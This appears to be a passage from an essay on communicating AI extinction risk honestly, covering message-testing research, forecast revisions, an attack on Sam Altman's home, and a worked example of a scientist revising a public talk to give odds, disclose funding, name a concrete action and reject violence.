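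Nearly all these people work on AI or its risks, and journalists chose them because their cases were striking. The claim about apocalypse stories concerns ordinary people. A good example would be a voter who backed a campaign for AI audits, then dropped out because the end seemed certain, which is almost the opposite of what Blair, Soares and Henry did.

### Anxiety

Fear can also do harm without leading to any act. Altman linked the attack on his home to a time of "great anxiety" about AI, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026), but research on AI anxiety mostly concerns other fears. One widely used questionnaire, by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang, covers anxiety about learning to use AI, losing work to it, its misuse or malfunction, and humanlike machines. Someone losing sleep over a retraining deadline could score higher on it than someone losing sleep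 over extinction, so it can't show how much distress apocalypse stories cause.

Research on climate anxiety is further along. Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries. More anxious people had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the countries. They were more likely to take steps such as saving energy in 24, but more likely to take part in activism in only 12. Anxiety about a collective danger can evidently accompany action or distress, and often both. It seems to lead to private action more reliably than to activism, although the survey can't show which came first. People who are anxious about AI have few private actions to take, so they may be left with distress and no easy outlet for it, but this needs testing.

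### One in several million

If the charges against Moreno-Gama are true, his case shows that someone who believes AI threatens human extinction can go on to attack a person. It can't show how often this happens or whether the belief caused the attack.

In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of American voters thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The United States has roughly 170 million registered voters, so that is about 46 million people. If 20 of them had turned to violence because of this belief, which is a generous estimate, that would be one in 2.3 million. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence as of April. Cases are also difficult to count. Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over a gun fired near Altman's property, but Nolan (2026) reported that it was unclear whether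 the shooting was connected to him.

Many of those 46 million people probably hold the belief loosely. If only one in a thousand holds it with conviction, 20 attackers would be one in 2,300 of those 46,000 people. That is still rare, but much less comforting than one in 2.3 million, the rate for the whole group.

A low rate also doesn't refute Abrams, who claims only that the rhetoric raises the risk. If apocalypse stories doubled the number of attackers from 10 to 20, no poll would detect it, and the ten extra attackers could still kill people. The low rate does refute the stronger claim that believing in an AI apocalypse usually, or even occasionally, makes people dangerous. Tens of millions of people share that belief, so it is almost useless to police as a warning sign, and a much better one is someone asking a campaign group whether talk of violence will get them banned.

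## How to warn of extreme risks honestly and leave people something to do

Anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone has to decide how much of that to say in public. Some want to state it as bluntly as they believe it. Others would rather talk about jobs and children, which seem to move more people. Many critics want the talk of extinction to stop. Experiments can test which approach works, but they can't settle the part of the disagreement that is about what a speaker owes an audience.

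### Say it plainly

Nate Soares, who runs the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay he wrote a few months before his book with Yudkowsky came out. He thinks listeners pick up on a speaker's attitude, so someone who seems ashamed of believing AI is dangerous teaches them to find the belief shameful. At a dinner with an elected official, he says, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

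Soares also thinks that a mild remedy makes a grave warning sound false. By his account, SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required little more than annual safety reports. He asks why people would propose annual reports if they really believed everyone was going to die. He had advised the bill's drafters to be more explicit about extinction, but he noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance went on discussing AI regulation as a matter of competition with China or between companies.

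A friend who had helped to draft the bill concluded the opposite, that a weaker bill might have passed. Soares accepts that the veto is consistent with both views. Later events favour the friend's view, because in September 2025 the same governor signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its definition of a catastrophe includes an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so legislators could vote for it without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

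His other evidence is the response to the book. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would yet do so in public. Soares acknowledges that some of this evidence is filtered. Still, it suggests that blunt warnings can impress influential people, who are also best able to act on them. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has used the extinction argument to persuade more than 100 members of the UK parliament to back AI safety measures.

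Most listeners have much less power, and blunt warnings may numb them. Trippenbach and colleagues give two reasons, besides the fear of death, to expect a poor response. First, people underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI speeds up its own improvement feels unrealistic. Few people would guess that something that doubles every month is about a thousand times bigger after ten months. Second, people take in information more easily when it relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through a machine takeover. The team thinks *The Day After* had an advantage here because many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

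These are better reasons to expect indifference than to expect numbness. In the experiments so far, extinction warnings made people slightly more concerned and showed no clear sign of making them give up. The main evidence against blunt warnings is that they recruit few members of the public, which matters less when the speaker is talking privately with a senator.

### Lead with jobs and children

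Campaigners who need large numbers of people have good reason to talk about harms other than extinction. Extinction came last in the Seismic Foundation's message test in the United States and again in Britain, where Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

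Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worry about everyday harms will make AI a more important political issue and so create "policy demand" for rules that also reduce the larger risks. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, also wants AI to become a political issue about people's material lives.

The main objection is that this approach can hide the speaker's real reason. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He distrusts organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. Ng has interests of his own, since his company teaches AI courses and he supports a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development. But it is fair to ask, as he does, whether critics hold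 a consistent position or promote whichever concern will sway the public at the time.

A campaigner who fears that AI could cause human extinction can pass this test while arguing for rules about children and chatbots, as long as she would want the same rules if extinction were impossible. She fails it if her listeners would feel tricked on learning her real motive.

Hiding the reason also has a practical drawback, because a government can grant what a campaign asks for and ignore the danger behind it. The 1963 test ban treaty reduced fallout, but the arms race continued. A campaign about jobs might win money for retraining, which would do nothing to control a superintelligence.

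She could talk mostly about children and add one sentence saying she also fears something worse. The Seismic test compared the themes separately, so it doesn't show whether that sentence would lose her audience.

### Leave extinction out

Critics who want less talk of extinction can point to expert opinion. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggests that most are not concerned about an existential threat. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), most AI experts say there is no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Repeating every warning could make a minority view look like a consensus. Exaggerated fears can also lead to deaths. Ng blames fear of nuclear power for millions of premature deaths, because the energy sources used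 in its place polluted the air.

A danger can be real without being imminent. Many people who warn of extinction are talking about future systems and agree that the risk from existing ones is low.

If experts stayed silent, they would also be withholding their sincere judgement from the public. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) treat this as a danger in itself, because a society can't assess a risk if researchers don't feel comfortable saying what they think. They cite an argument that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, likewise lists reticence among the reasons worst cases are so hard to write about.

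Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who says we expect people to consider which of their possible mistakes would do more harm. An emergency department keeps many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because a patient who is having one could die if sent home. A court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. By this reasoning, a researcher who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of extinction but keeps quiet for fear of looking foolish is risking the worse mistake. She should say what she believes, though not always first or at length, and so should researchers who think the risk is negligible.

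### When the date passes

Naming a year makes a warning more vivid, but it also gives people a date on which to declare it wrong. In January 2026, newspapers reported changes to the forecasts in *AI 2027*. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the revised forecasts put autonomous coding by AI in the early 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034. They did not include a new date for the destruction of humanity.

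The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports substantial errors in the coverage. Reporters had compared 2027, which was the forecasters' most likely year, with the median of a newer forecast. If a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, and 10 per cent in each of the next few years, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 per cent. A reporter who compares the two will announce a three-year delay even though the forecaster hasn't changed her mind.

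The forecasters moved their dates somewhat later, then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if it had to give up all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid 2028. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes the same two shifts. In their next update, Kokotajlo and his colleagues judged that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed they had predicted. Their biggest error was expecting the public to rank AI as a more important issue by then than it did.

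Rode and Fischbeck (2021) point out in *Apocalypse now? Communicating extreme forecasts* that people can only ever see forecasts of the end of the world fail, because nobody would be left to see one come true. According to Labroots (2021), they looked at 79 predictions of climate apocalypse going back to 1970 and think repeated failures can undermine trust in the science. This is plausible, but a collection of forecasts can't show how much trust people lost.

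The study also found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. More careful forecasts therefore tend to be less visible. Rode advises anyone who wants people to believe a big prediction to get some small ones right first. An AI researcher could publish what she expects models to be able to do in six months, and then publish how accurate she was.

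Even a careful forecaster will give opponents something to use. Net Zero Watch's *The downgrading of the climate apocalypse* attacks climate experts over RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions that researchers now treat as less plausible. The group, which campaigns against climate policies, compares the episode to the flawed intelligence that justified the Iraq war. But RCP8.5 described what would happen if emissions reached a certain level. Anyone who publishes a scenario should state its assumptions prominently and repeat them when journalists leave them out.

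### Revising a warning: the odds and the speaker

Suppose Marta, a computer scientist, is giving a short talk in December 2026 at the public library in the American town where Ruth, the school secretary, lives. Marta's draft is one sentence long.

> AI will kill us all.

Official guidance on delivering bad news comes mostly from disasters and epidemics. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tells officials to be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (2025) summarises nine steps that Reynolds proposed in 2002 for handling a crisis. Under these steps, officials check the facts, notify other organisations and get approvals before releasing anything to the public, and collect feedback afterwards.

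The same article includes Peter Sandman's formula "perceived risk = hazard + outrage", which means that people may react strongly to a small hazard that angers them and hardly at all to a large one that doesn't. This guidance assumes that officials know what the public should do, which is seldom true of AI. But Marta's draft already fails the test of being right, because she doesn't believe it and thinks the chance is about one in ten.

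> If companies build AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it, I think there is about a one in ten chance that it will kill everyone. Many researchers think the chance is much lower, and nobody can calculate it.

The revision gives the odds, what they depend on and how much experts disagree. There is fairly good evidence that she won't lose much trust by including these. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Adding a numerical range to a figure hardly reduced trust in it, while a vague verbal statement of uncertainty reduced trust more. But the experiments tested facts such as unemployment figures, not forecasts of extinction. Rode and Fischbeck's results also suggest that a hedged warning will spread less online.

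She also needs to say which outcome the number refers to. Dario Amodei has spoken of a 25 per cent chance that things "go really, really badly", and the economics newsletter Noahpinion treats this as much the same as AI dooming humanity. But a permanent dictatorship would also count as things going very badly, even if everyone survived.

Wording can make the same odds sound better or worse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends saying that a risk has a 10 per cent chance of happening rather than a 90 per cent chance of not happening, because the second wording may encourage people to take more risks. Marta could give both figures if she doesn't want to steer her audience.

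> I don't work for an AI company, but a charity that worries about this danger pays for part of my research.

A speaker who discloses who pays her tells the audience about her interests. Support for disclosure is weaker and comes mainly from surveys showing distrust. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues used, 42 per cent thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. Nobody knows whether disclosure would win over the 42 per cent. The better argument is that listeners are entitled to know. Price warns against dismissing experts because of their supposed motives, but he makes an exception where motives bear on credibility, and people can judge that only if they know who is paying.

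The same applies to people who repeat the warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that AI safety groups have been approaching online creators, including the hosts of the science channel Veritasium. Viewers should be told if a group pays for a video or helps to write it.

Speakers should also give every audience the same account of the danger. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, contrasts two statements by Sam Altman. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Speaking to Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and children's safety, but left out extinction. Abrams quotes him warning senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", but a legislator who heard only that would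 not have known how severe he thought the harm could be.

### Revising a warning: who decides and what to ask

> OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies trying to build such systems. They could stop, and Congress could make them.

Marta has now named the people and institutions whose decisions matter. The AI experiments haven't compared warnings that name a company with warnings that name only "AI", so the case for naming those responsible rests mostly on the hidden agency argument. Social Change Lab's trial gives some indirect support, because anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. Sandman and Valenti also recommended anger as a way to get people to act. After the attack on Altman's home, though, it is safer to direct that anger at companies and their decisions than at individuals.

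These sentences also remove any suggestion that the outcome is inevitable. Waging Nonviolence (2026) argues that the industry spreads the idea of unstoppable progress to make people complacent. Officials can also make progress sound unstoppable. Soares quotes JD Vance, who was asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control and said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Marta can admit that this is a real difficulty without presenting the race as inevitable. The evidence here is also indirect, since the AI experiments haven't compared the wording "will" with "could".

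> Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, wants the next Congress to ban AI that builds better AI. Write to your representative this week. Ask whether they will vote for that ban and, if not, what they would do instead.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so a letter of support sent in December would probably be wasted. It isn't yet clear whether the new Congress will take up Casar's narrower ban. The second question lets people write even if they think a ban goes too far and would prefer compulsory audits.

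The best-supported part of the warning is the inclusion of an action that might work, because health messages had a larger effect when they said that the recommended action works. Participants in Goldwert and colleagues' climate experiment did less when an opportunity to act came later in the survey, and the researchers suggest that campaigns ask for demanding actions early and ask for fewer of them. Marta should therefore hand out paper and envelopes before the audience asks questions, and leave out the newsletter and the petition. The researchers also cite evidence that American officials underestimate how much their constituents support clean energy policies. If the same is true of AI, a representative would learn something new from a constituent's letter.

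The instruction to write to Congress is deliberately direct. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes a randomised trial with Extinction Rebellion that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. Some adverts for local events urged people to take part, while others politely invited them (LSE, *New insights on how climate movements can use social media*, 2026). The adverts that urged people worked better. However, responding to an advert is much easier than writing to Congress, and a library audience may not like being told what to do.

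The right request depends on who is listening. At a meeting of head teachers, Marta could ask them to demand test results before buying software that flags struggling pupils. Some tools already connect risks to remedies. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), designed after 40 people were consulted about what they needed, pairs risks, where possible, with mitigations that people without technical knowledge can understand.

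California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, but its supporters proposed a narrower one, which he signed in 2025.

This sentence is for Ruth, who doubts that a letter would do any good. Goldwert's most consistently effective message included a success story about the Sunrise Movement, a group of young activists who had helped get climate measures into the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

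Studies of solutions journalism, which reports on responses to problems as well as the problems themselves, are less encouraging about action. The media scholar Karen McIntyre had people read news stories about a social problem. Those whose story included an effective solution felt less negative and liked the article more, but they were no more likely to act or to say they would. Good news alone probably isn't enough to get people to act. Goldwert's message also told people what they could do and what they would gain by joining in, and asked them to write about it, which may explain the difference.

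The success must also be real. Waging Nonviolence (2025) wrongly credits San Francisco's ban on facial recognition to outrage over Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after a system misidentified him. San Francisco passed the ban in May 2019, and the arrest was in January 2020. A better example is the settlement Williams won in 2024, in which Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone. Examples can also go out of date. Congress cut back many of the Inflation Reduction Act's climate measures in 2025, so a campaigner using the Sunrise example now would have to mention the cuts.

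Modest claims are easier to defend. Goldwert and colleagues cite a finding that more than a quarter of fossil fuel projects that met local resistance were cancelled, suspended or delayed. An audience can believe that because it implies that most of the projects went ahead.

> However frightened or angry you are, don't threaten or hurt anyone. Violence would be wrong even if it worked.

The evidence for this part is thin, because a few violent cases can't show whether such a sentence prevents an attack. Daniel Moreno-Gama, if he is guilty, ignored similar warnings. But the sentence takes only a few seconds to say, and a speaker who has just told an audience that everyone may die has a particular duty to say that the danger doesn't justify violence. A poster advertising the talk doesn't need to include it.

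The finished talk is about 170 words long. Most of the findings it relies on come from messages that researchers tested separately, often on other subjects, so its parts may work less well together. Marta could test the talk by giving it at some randomly chosen libraries and her original sentence at others, then asking representatives' offices how many letters arrived from each town.

### Other speakers

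Marta is a scientist, so her main duty is to separate what she knows from what she fears. Bengio does this well in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he says that the case for danger falls short of certainty, but that with such high stakes we need very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. A scientist should also say where her expertise ends, since knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make anyone an authority on legislation. Price would also have national academies and leading journals remind both sides how risk management works.

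If OpenAI gave the same talk, the request to write to Congress would sound evasive, because the company can act without waiting for a law. A company should say which test results would make it stop and who has the authority to stop it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that just stating that a risk exists communicates it poorly, because this ignores how the audience will understand it and whether anyone will behave differently. The paper recommends different versions for engineers, regulators and the public, which is sensible as long as every version describes the risk as equally large.

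Most news organisations wouldn't tell readers to support a bill, but journalists can report which committee will consider it, when, and what its opponents propose instead. They can also ask anyone who puts a percentage on the risk what outcome it covers, over what period and on what assumptions, and include the answers near the top of the story.

Campaigners have more freedom to tell people what to do, but they also have more reason to consider who should deliver the message. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s in which voters took their cues mainly from people they knew in their own communities. Ada, who once got the council to install a pedestrian crossing, might have an easier time than Marta persuading Ruth to write.

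Novelists and makers of fictional films don't have to give the probability of a disaster or tell people how to contact a congressman, and stopping to do so would spoil a thriller. Documentaries are different because they are presented as true. Abrams describes the trailer for *The AI Doc*, in which one speaker says "This is the last mistake [humanity] will ever get to make." Documentary-makers who use such a line should tell viewers how many experts disagree.

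In fiction, the important choice is which characters can act. Vivid stories about identifiable people raise concern more than statistics do, but *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* warns that they can raise too much concern, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done about nuclear power. A writer can keep the horror and still show the meeting where people approve the machine and someone votes against it. *The Day After* had no character who opposed nuclear weapons, but its writer could have added one without making the bombs less frightening.
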